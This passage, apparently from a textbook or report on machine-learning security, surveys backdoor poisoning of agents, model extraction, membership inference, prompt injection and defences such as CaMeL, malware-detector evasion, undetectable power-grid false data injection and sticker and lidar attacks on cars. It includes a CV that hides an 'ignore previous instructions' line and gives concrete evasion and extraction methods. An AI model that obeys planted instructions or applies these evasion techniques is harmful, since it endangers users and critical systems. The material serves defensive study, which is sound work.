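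These results needed far more than 250 poisoned documents, since a dose of 0.1% was about 500,000. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. So the number of documents needed probably depends on how complicated the planted behaviour is, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. One run is not enough to show how steep the relationship is. Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can catch such small amounts of poison, and think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical.

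### Model extraction and membership inference

In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model and, with enough answers, can build a copy of it. The model behaves normally throughout and answers the queries correctly.

An attacker can copy the linear stop-sign classifier exactly if the service returns the full score. The attacker first sends an all-black picture, in which every input is 0, so the score is b. The attacker then sends a picture in which one pixel is 1 and the rest are 0, and the score is b plus that pixel's weight. Repeating this for each of the 10,000 pixels reveals every parameter after 10,001 queries in total.

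Returning only "stop sign" or "something else" makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The attacker takes one picture from each class and queries the model on the picture halfway between them, then keeps halving the interval in which the answer changes. Twenty halvings locate the boundary to about a millionth of the original distance. In general, 10,000 boundary points determine the whole boundary, so the attack needs about 200,000 queries instead of 10,001. For a large neural network, the attacker usually collects many queries and answers and trains a substitute model on them. The substitute's parameters will differ from the original's, but its answers may be close enough to be useful.

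The owner loses some of the value of the money spent on training. The copy also helps with evasion, because the attacker can compute gradients on it and then try the resulting inputs on the original. Goodfellow and colleagues found that altered inputs often transfer. When they built inputs against each of two networks and tried them on the other, the error rates were 19.6% in one direction and 40.9% in the other, compared with about 1% on unaltered digits.

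Encryption and access controls protect the file that holds the parameters, but an extraction attacker never opens the file and may have a valid paid account. Limiting the number of queries makes the attack slower and more expensive, but it also hinders honest customers who send many queries.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. If every patient in the training set had the same disease, learning that a patient's scan was included reveals that patient's diagnosis. The attacker gives the model the record and checks how confident its prediction is. Training reduces the model's errors on its training records, so it tends to be more confident about those than about similar records it wasn't trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training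 set if the model's confidence is above a chosen threshold.

How much the attacker learns depends on how likely membership was to begin with. Suppose the threshold flags 60% of members and 20% of non-members. If half of the attacker's records come from the training set, 75% of the flagged records are members. If only one in a thousand comes from the training set, 0.3% of the flagged records are members. The same leak could therefore endanger the patients of a small clinic but reveal almost nothing about a random member of the public.

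Restricting access to the patient database does not stop this attack, because the attacker gets the information through the model. Deleting names from the training data doesn't help either, since the attacker already knows whose record it is.

Differential privacy helps, and it is one of the few defences in machine learning that come with a proof. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of every possible result by at most a chosen factor. With a factor of 1.1, an attacker who started with even odds that a record was in the training set can finish with odds of at most 1.1 to 1, or about 52%. But the noise generally makes the model less accurate, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

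### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruitment system that asks a language model whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no direct access to the system and only writes something that it will later read.

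In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an article by David C, one of its technical directors. He wrote it because he had noticed security professionals often mistook prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection, a flaw they have known how to fix for years.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks, as in "find the customer whose name is '…'". If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest. A parameterised query prevents this. The website first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, then sends the visitor's text separately as a value. The database compares that text with the stored names and never runs any of it.

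A language model has no such placeholder, since it receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens. Developers can make an attack harder by putting markers around the CV or training the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. But the markers are also tokens, and other text may override the learned priority. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that no remedy will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

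David C suggests thinking of the model as a deputy. In a classic "confused deputy" flaw, a program with high privileges carries out a request for someone with lower privileges. A programmer can normally correct this, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and limit what the attacker can then do. For instance, an agent that reads e-mail from strangers shouldn't have any tool its owner wouldn't give a stranger. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the job may not be a good use for a language model.

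Tests of defences that only reword the prompt or filter the text support him. Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks in which the agent reads text containing planted instructions. In *NOMOS* (2026), 46.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Marking the untrusted text lowered this to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request lowered it to 31.9%.

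Filters can seem much more effective than they are if they are tested only against standard attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence in place. A filter called PIGuard stopped all of the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

Some recent models resist the standard attacks on their own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They warn that this does not mean the model is immune, because their attacks were not adaptive, and a large trial of adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model it included.

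### Putting the boundary outside the model

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) accepted that a model can't reliably separate commands from data, so they had ordinary software do it instead. Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs other programs step by step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and e-mail a summary to Julie. The first model receives only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no access to tools. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can also check a security policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people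 allowed to read it.

If the notes contain an instruction to send a copy to an outsider, the second model may well be fooled, but it can't send anything. The first model chose the tools and wrote the program before anyone opened the notes. The attacker can still corrupt the summary. If the program contains a choice ("if the meeting is on Monday, do this, otherwise do that"), the notes can also influence which branch it takes, but they can't add a new one.

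CaMeL is quite close to a parameterised query, because the command is complete before the untrusted text arrives. It doesn't refute the NCSC's argument, because the models inside it are as confusable as before. David C cites Debenedetti and colleagues' work as one of the first major publications on dealing with prompt injection through design.

According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), an agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks in the original tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests also found that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but that it reduces the number of completed tasks much more. One of these tests, in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), mostly used small models that people can run on their own computers.

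| Test | Models | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Fall in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 5 commercial | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | 5, mostly commercial | 1.8–52.4% | 0–1.8% | 25–51 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open, mostly small | 16.7% | 0.14% | 34.5 points |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 21.6 points come from industrial maintenance tasks and the other figures come from AgentDojo or variants of it. But the differences between models are informative. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. CaMeL requires a model to write a correct program for handling data it hasn't read, and weak models are bad at this. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the program failed to run in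 up to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Repeated attempts to repair the programs helped raise average token use from 28,000 to almost 94,000 per task.

Security policies further reduce CaMeL's usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any, so their figures reflect only the effect of the fixed program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies switched on, CaMeL completed only 7 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's chat section. The interpreter also has to be secure, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of a subset of Python makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information.

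Some tasks don't suit the design however good the model is. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. The first model can't write a program for this in advance, because the actions are in the untrusted text. This is a serious restriction, because people often use agents to avoid spelling out every step. Such requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent. Ma, Li and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of these cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the whole task.

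CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them. Each ran CaMeL. An attacker's instruction in the database passed harmlessly through the first agent and the coordinator as data. But the coordinator then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in the request as coming from its user and e-mailed job applicants' details to an outsider. After the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

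Xu and colleagues propose a design that uses fewer tokens because the model writes no program. The model lists its planned actions before reading any untrusted text, and ordinary code then checks that every recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the average task used about 17,000 tokens, fewer than with no defence. But the agents completed only 28.1% of tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 59.4% without the defence. The check also doesn't cover the wording of messages, so an attacker could still influence what the agent writes to the right person.

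An organisation can therefore have an agent that almost never takes an action chosen by an attacker, if it accepts that the agent will complete fewer tasks. That may be worthwhile for a bank's payment agent. Stronger models seem to be reducing the number of tasks lost, but they won't help with requests that let text written by a stranger determine the action.

### Why nobody can simply patch the model

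AI-specific attacks are harder to deal with than attacks on ordinary software, partly because nobody can write the full set of rules for a learned model. The programmers of a customer database, by contrast, can write down in advance that it must not show one customer another's orders. A tester can check that rule, and a programmer can find the code that breaks it.

A full specification for the stop-sign classifier would give the right answer for every possible picture. Developers can't write one, so they train the model on examples instead. The examples settle the answer for some pictures and leave it open for the rest, and evasion attacks use the rest. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, standard training doesn't specify that the model should resist adversarial inputs. It also doesn't specify what the model should do with a poisoner's secret trigger, because the developer doesn't know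 about it.

During a model extraction or membership inference attack, every answer the model gives may be correct. A specification of correct answers does not cover how much an attacker may learn from thousands of answers, or from the confidence score attached to one.

A rule against following any instructions found in a document would block prompt injections, but it would also block legitimate tasks, such as one in AgentDojo that requires the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them. Whether the agent should obey depends on who wrote the document and what the user wanted, and the text alone may not be enough to determine either.

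A developer can't repair only the fault, because the same parameters contribute to many answers, and retraining may not remove it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on altered digits as well as normal ones, its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the answers it still got wrong was 81.4%.

Backdoors can be just as hard to remove. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a planted backdoor worked every time in an agent with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced its success rate to 40%, and after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks, the rate was 44%. The researchers could measure this because they had planted the trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run the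 same test, and so can't tell whether retraining has removed the backdoor.

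## How the application decides which attacks are possible

The attack on the stop-sign classifier worked because the attacker could raise or lower each of 10,000 pixels independently. Few attackers have that much freedom. A criminal who wants to get a malicious phone app past a malware detector (a program that sorts apps into harmful and harmless) has to alter code, and one wrong instruction can stop the app from running. An attacker who wants to deceive a power company may have to break into a substation before they can change any numbers.

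### Five things the application fixes

How input reaches a system determines what an attacker can change. The author of a malicious app writes the whole file, and the detector receives it unchanged. Sound may arrive as a file or through a microphone. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) compares attacks from several fields, including one on speech recognition whose altered recordings still worked after MP3 compression, but not after being played aloud. The same recording could therefore fool a service that accepts uploads but not one that takes sound from a microphone.

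The application also determines what an altered input must still do. A malicious PDF has to open and contact the attacker's server, and a reworded sentence has to keep its meaning. An altered photograph only has to look right to a person, and even that is unnecessary if no one looks at it.

The attacker's potential gain determines which wrong answer is useful and how much effort the attack is worth. A malware author wants the detector to classify the malware as harmless, and usually gains nothing if it flags somebody else's app. One version that gets through may infect many phones, so it is worth making many versions even if most of them fail.

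An attacker can use an application's feedback to tell whether an attempt is getting closer to success. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by someone who knew nothing about a detector's inner workings but could see its score for each altered app. On a newer set of apps, the paper's own attack fooled the most resistant detector with 66% of apps within 10 queries and 85% within 40. An older attack fooled it with 9% and 30% at the same limits. A limit on queries would therefore hold back the older attack much more than the new one.

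Finally, the harm depends on what happens after a wrong output. If the detector is the only check, the malicious app goes straight to people's phones. If a second scanner or a human analyst also examines it, the attacker has to fool them too.

### From a list of features to a working file

Researchers often study evasion in terms of the numbers a model receives. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, turns each app into a list of ones and zeros that record whether the app has particular features, such as a permission it requests, a web address in its code or a system function it calls. A 2025 competition for such detectors allowed up to 1,461,078 features, according to *DeepTrust* (2025).

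Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of possible lists the feature space, and the set of real objects, here apps, the problem space. A procedure φ turns an app z into its list x, so φ(z) = x. An attacker who knows the detector can often calculate a change δ such that the detector classifies x + δ as harmless. To carry out the attack, however, the attacker needs an installable app z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Usually φ can't be reversed to find one, because different apps can share a list and some lists belong to no app.

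The attacker therefore has to alter the app itself, and Pierazzi and colleagues describe four constraints on how:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. For example, the attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object keeps the meaning or behaviour that matters. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers choose a set of tests that both versions must pass.
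- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers often need human judges to check this.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the changes survive whatever the defender does to the input before the model receives it, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code.

Attacks that neglect the last constraint can be easy to stop. One attack on a Windows malware detector added carefully chosen bytes to the end of a program. The program didn't use those bytes, so a defender could delete them without breaking it.

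Satisfying the constraints usually changes features the attacker did not intend to change. To add a call to a system function, the attacker may also have to add the values the function needs and the code it depends on, which can introduce other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the detector scores x + δ + η, where x is the original feature vector and δ is the intended change.

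Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above 0, and a malicious file scores 1.8. The attacker has three permitted additions, which lower the score by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Without side effects, the three together would bring the score to −0.2 and the file would pass. Their side effects add 0.3, so the file scores 0.1 and the detector still flags it. A researcher who used the unconstrained calculation from the stop-sign example, which omits side effects, would have reported a successful attack.

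Side effects can also help the attacker. In software, attackers generally can't predict them exactly, because the same code can have different side effects in different programs. A careful attacker therefore aims for a score well below the threshold. If the attacker in the example found a fourth addition that lowered the score by 0.4 without side effects, the file would score −0.3 and pass.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the features fools the model, no permitted change to the object will either, because every change to the object is also a change to its features. They prove that the converse holds if the attacker can give every feature any permitted value without side effects. Digital images roughly meet this condition, since the attacker can set each pixel separately, but apps don't. A successful attack on an app's list of features therefore doesn't prove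 that anyone could carry out the attack on the real app.

A failed attack on the features is stronger evidence, but only if the tester has described the permitted changes correctly. Some researchers limit the number of features an attacker may change. This makes sense for images, where large changes are visible, but a malware author has no particular reason to change only 20 features. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features makes detectors look more robust than they are. The organisers of the 2025 competition tested detectors with attacks in both spaces and required each detector to flag fewer than 1% of harmless apps.

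### Getting malicious apps past a detector

Pierazzi and colleagues applied their account to DREBIN, a linear classifier like the one in the stop-sign example, and to Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN. Sec-SVM spreads the weights more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more features. The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector.

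One attack on Android malware detectors copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one. It selects code containing a feature that the detector associates with harmless apps, and copies everything that code depends on. The added code sits behind a condition that is never true, so the phone never runs it and the malware should behave as before. Because a defender could delete code that never runs, the researchers built the condition from a logic puzzle that is very hard to solve by inspecting the program. To keep the app plausible, they let each transplanted piece add at most one permission, which can't be one that Android classes as dangerous.

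Every altered app that was built successfully fooled the detector, but this 100% success rate leaves out apps that failed to build because of errors in FlowDroid, the tool that moved the code. If these count as failures, the success rate was between 73.3% and 89.5%, depending on the detector and on how far below the threshold the attack aimed. Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features but stopped none of the completed apps. It also recognised fewer of the 5,952 malicious test apps before any alteration, 4,108 compared with 5,330 for the original classifier.

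The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. This shows that an app opens, but not that it can still steal anything. Scano and colleagues repeated the attack with a stricter test and got much worse results. With the published code, only 4 of 100 apps built successfully when the attack targeted DREBIN, and none did when it targeted Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to a conflict between the hidden condition and the transplanting tool. After they fixed it, every app built successfully and evaded detection, but none of the 50 they ran got past startup, because Android rejected some of the added code.

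After a second repair, all 50 apps ran on a real phone. Scano and colleagues then compared the system functions that each app called before and after the attack. Only 32 passed according to their results table, though they report 38 in the text. The attack also had larger side effects than expected, changing an average of 20.7 features instead of 5.0 against DREBIN and 26.6 instead of 13.3 against Sec-SVM.

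These results support the theory of Pierazzi and colleagues, but not their claim that the attack was already practical on a large scale. Scano and colleagues have a reason to criticize the attack, since they propose a rival, DroidBreaker, but they also repaired the older code, which then evaded both detectors. Losing a third of the apps might not deter a criminal who can alter each one in a couple of minutes.

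DroidBreaker makes small edits rather than transplanting large pieces of code. It can also hide features, for example by encrypting a web address. Pierazzi and colleagues had avoided hiding code because antivirus companies often treat that as a sign of malware. Against the same two detectors, DroidBreaker changed an average of 8.6 components per app, compared with 913.5 for the repaired transplant attack, and 46 of 50 apps kept their behaviour.

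Hiding code did not prevent DroidBreaker from working against commercial scanners. Scano and colleagues uploaded apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with about 70 scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Part of this drop probably did not come from fooling a model, because signing the original apps with a new certificate alone lowered the figure to 22%.

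A defence can also depend on which transformations are available. If attackers can only add features, a developer can use a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a file gains a feature. The three additions in the example would then be useless. But Pierazzi and colleagues cite tests on Windows malware in which such classifiers raised many false alarms and reduced the detection rate by an average of 13%. An attacker who can hide features, as DroidBreaker does, can still lower the score.

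### False readings in a power grid

An application can also make an attack possible when the system contains no learned model. The control centre of a power grid needs to know the condition of the whole network, including quantities that it doesn't measure directly. It calculates these from meter readings, a process called state estimation. There are usually more meters than unknown quantities, so engineers can detect faulty meters by checking whether the readings are consistent with each other. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker could falsify readings while keeping them consistent.

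They used a simplified model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of readings and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a matrix, or table of numbers, that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates Hx̂, the readings the meters should show if the estimate is right. The residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the size of the difference between the actual readings and the calculated ones. If it exceeds a threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

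In a grid with one unknown, x, and two equally accurate meters, H = (1, 2) means that the first meter should show x and the second 2x. Readings of (5, 10) give an estimate of 5 and a residual of 0. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 6, the best estimate becomes 5.2, for which the meters should show 5.2 and 10.4. The readings differ from these by 0.8 and −0.4, so the residual is √(0.64 + 0.16), or about 0.89, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch the attack.

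But if the attacker changes the readings to (6, 12), they fit an estimate of 6 perfectly. The residual is 0 again, even though the estimate is now wrong by 1.

The attacker in this example added (1, 2) to the readings, which is H times 1. In a larger grid, the attacker chooses a list of errors, c, to introduce into the estimate, and adds a = Hc to the readings. These are the readings that the meters would have shown if the real state of the grid had differed by c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c. The difference between the readings and the values that fit the estimate is then

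(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before the attack. The check can only show whether the meters agree with one another, and after the attack they agree on a false state. It therefore places no limit on the size of c.

An attacker who controls only the first meter can still shift the estimate a little, because the check allows small errors. Raising the first reading from 5 to 5.5 shifts the estimate by 0.1 and gives a residual of about 0.45, which is below the threshold.

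The attack requires a lot of access, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge in the longer journal version of their paper. The attacker has to know H, which normally only the control centre knows, and which changes whenever equipment breaks down or goes out of service for maintenance. The attacker also has to tamper with the meters, or with their readings before the control centre uses them, and many of the meters are in guarded substations.

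The attacker may need only a few meters, though. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who could choose which ones to compromise needed only 10 in most cases to introduce a specific error into one chosen quantity. If any undetected error would do, an ordinary PC took about 0.11 seconds to find an attack that used at most four meters. An attacker who couldn't choose, and had a random 30% of the meters, could carry out an undetectable attack only about 60% of the time.

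A saboteur might be satisfied with any false picture of the power grid, but a fraudster needs particular errors in particular places. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) describes an attacker who falsifies the measured flows on certain lines. This changes how congested the lines appear, which changes electricity prices at chosen points to suit bids the attacker has already made.

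The attacker may also have to deceive people. Control-centre staff usually help make decisions based on the estimate, and Liu and colleagues think experienced operators might notice something odd. The harm therefore depends on what staff do with a false estimate, which the equation can't predict.

The simplified model is less accurate for large grids because the real relationship between the readings and the state is nonlinear. Liu and colleagues accept that this may limit the attack's impact. They also cite a 2010 attack by Sandberg and colleagues that uses the full model and requires less knowledge of the system. Later work in this direction includes *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021).

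One defence is to protect enough meters that the attacker can't make a consistent set of false readings. In the example, protecting either meter is enough to prevent a perfectly hidden attack. Bobba and colleagues calculated a lower bound on how many meters an operator would have to protect in a real grid. Sandberg and colleagues developed ways to measure the least effort an attacker needs to reach a target undetected, which an operator can use to find the grid's weakest points.

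Kosut and colleagues also used information from outside the readings, namely which states of the grid are likely. If x has stayed close to 5 all day, an estimate of 6 is suspicious even if the residual is 0. An attacker could respond by introducing only errors that look normal, but these would probably do less harm.

### Which parts of a threat model carry over

The same five questions apply to a malware detector and a power grid, but the answers have little in common.

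| Question | Android malware detector | Power-grid state estimation |
|---|---|---|
| How does input arrive? | As a file that the attacker wrote | From many meters, some of them in guarded substations |
| What must an altered input still do? | Run and carry out the malicious task | Agree with the other readings |
| What does the attacker gain? | Access to people's phones | Disruption, or profit from altered prices |
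| How much feedback is there? | Possibly a verdict or score for every attempt | Probably little, and a failed attempt may raise an alarm |
| What happens after a wrong output? | The app gets through unless another check stops it | Operators act on a false estimate or notice the problem |

A general standard can include the questions, as well as the terms for what an attacker knows, such as white-box and black-box. It could also require testers to produce a real altered object, count failed attempts to build one as failed attacks, and check that the object still does what the attacker needs.

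The proof about a = Hc doesn't depend on electricity, so the same attack should work wherever an operator fits a linear model to sensor readings and relies on the residual to detect false ones. A factory might do this to estimate flows through its pipes. But the proof doesn't cover who can reach the factory's sensors or find out its H.

Specialists in each field have to write their own answers, and a single field may need several versions. For example, an attacker can add unused bytes to the end of a Windows program without affecting how it runs, but Scano and colleagues had to rebuild each Android app and check that the phone accepted it. A grid operator also has to revise its answers when a new line or a newly protected substation changes which false readings an attacker can produce.

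## Attacks through sensors in road vehicles and biometric recognition

A car's camera records whatever stands beside the road, and a phone's camera records whoever holds it, so an attacker can change a model's input by changing what is in front of the camera. Unlike in the stop-sign calculation, the attacker cannot set each pixel separately. The change has to work after printing, in daylight and while the camera moves. In a car, it also has to work despite whatever the rest of the vehicle does with the model's output.

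### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting black and white stickers on it. To design the stickers, they searched for a pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + P + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M equals 1 where stickers may go and 0 everywhere else. It keeps the pattern on the sign, and the researchers shaped it like graffiti so that people would ignore the stickers. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the weight of that term. P penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

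In the last term, which contains the attack, f is the classifier, y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants ("speed limit 45"), and J measures how far the classifier is from giving that answer. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign from a different distance, at a different angle or in different light, and Tᵢ shifts and tilts the pattern to match. Because it averages over many pictures, the search favours a pattern that works from most positions over one that works perfectly from a single position.

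With a stationary camera, the best stickers produced the classification "speed limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle. With the camera in a car approaching at up to 20 mph, they did so in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Another set, shaped like graffiti of the words "love" and "hate", worked from only two thirds of the stationary positions.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier they had built themselves, not a car. They had full knowledge of the classifier and cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the success rate fell to about 70%. They also guessed that a car would classify a series of frames and take a majority vote, in which case stickers that cause misclassification in 84.8% of frames would usually make the vote wrong.

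*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed limit signs. The result showed that a commercial product could fail, but not how common such failures would be across products.

### Thirty tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the US. Each car had a camera system that recognises signs and displays them to the driver. The researchers wanted to hide signs from these systems without knowing how the systems worked.

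The teams of Eykholt, Zhao and Jia had each published attacks that hid signs even from models the attackers had not examined. None had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. They computed each attack on two publicly available models and hoped the resulting stickers would also work on the cars.

Each sign had six doctored versions. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so testing every version on each of the five pairs of car and sign took 30 tests. In each test, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather.

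In 28 of the 30 tests, the car displayed the correct sign all three times. In the other two, both on the same car, the attack hid the stop sign all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

The low average doesn't mean that commercial cars are safer than research models. The two attacks that worked had succeeded only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time in the original papers, so the stop-sign recognition in that car seems to have been unusually weak. Wang and colleagues estimate that their sample represents at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all sales by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

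### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

Part of the explanation may be that some cars store a sign once they have recognised it. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues displayed an ordinary sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and responded as if it were still there, clearing a stop sign only after passing its position.

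To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the model during every period in which the car could store the sign. To make the car display a sign that doesn't exist, the attacker needs to succeed in only one of them. If there are m such periods and the attack has the same chance x of succeeding in each, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

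An attacker with a 50% chance of success in each of five periods hides a real sign 3% of the time but makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Averaging over the frames would give 50% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas in which the success rate can vary with distance. They applied it to attackers who knew everything about the model:

| Attack that hides a stop sign | Average success over all distances | Estimated success against a car that stores signs |
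|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's team | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attack by Eykholt's team worked every time at 25 to 30 metres, but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. An average hides this low success rate at close range, which matters because a car that stores signs needs to detect a sign only once. The same method gives an estimated success rate of 87.6% for a false stop sign designed by Zhao and colleagues.

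The estimates for hidden signs may be too low because multiplying the rates treats the periods as independent. A sticker that fools the model at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19. Memory doesn't explain the differences between the four cars, since the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the systems to find out what caused the differences.

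The formulas also don't cover the original attack by Eykholt and colleagues, in which the car reads one sign as another. In that case, the attacker has to succeed from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but at close range if later readings replace earlier ones.

### Infrared light and false echoes

More recent attacks avoid another disadvantage of stickers, their visibility to people. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light, which many cameras detect but people can't see. Their device relies on persistence of vision, which makes rapidly moving lights appear to form a steady picture. An attacker can switch it on remotely and change the picture, so the sign can look normal until the chosen car arrives.

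Kühr and colleagues report high success rates for two signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. They tested models rather than complete cars, so the difference Wang and colleagues found between the two may apply here too. But remote control makes the attack more serious, because a passer-by who inspects the sign before the attack will find nothing.

Some cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. Light travels about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so if the echo returns after t nanoseconds, the object is 0.3 × t / 2 metres away. For example, if the echo returns after 100 nanoseconds, the object is 15 metres away.

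An attacker can aim a laser at a lidar sensor and send it false echoes. To create a point 10 metres in front of the car, a false echo has to arrive about 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires. If the attacker stands 30 metres away, the sensor's pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to reach them, so they cannot answer that pulse in time. But lidars usually fire at regular intervals, so the attacker can predict the next pulse and time the false echo to match it.

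A few false points may not be enough for an attack, because the model still has to detect an object in them. In 2019, Cao and colleagues tried to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect a false obstacle in front of a car. Adding points blindly did not work. When they calculated where to put the points, the attack worked about 75% of the time, though they tested it on recorded data and not in a moving car. Radar has a similar weakness because it also relies on reflected signals.

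A defence against stickers does not prevent false lidar echoes. Combining camera and lidar readings may help, because the attacker then has to produce consistent false readings in both sensors. However, the manufacturer must decide what the car should do when the readings conflict. If it brakes whenever either sensor indicates an obstacle, an attacker who can fool one sensor can still stop the car.

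### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling new cars in the EU, Japan and many other countries, though not in the US. A manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle's development, production and use. An approval authority checks the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and respond to them.

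The regulation doesn't specify exactly how to do this, so many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021. Under the standard, engineers list what needs protection, work out how an attacker could cause harm, and rate the attack's feasibility and its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then decide what to do about each risk. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies.

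ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It deals with dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, design errors and hardware faults in a vehicle's AI parts. It requires developers to set safety requirements for those parts, manage the training and test data, and argue from evidence that the result is safe enough. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

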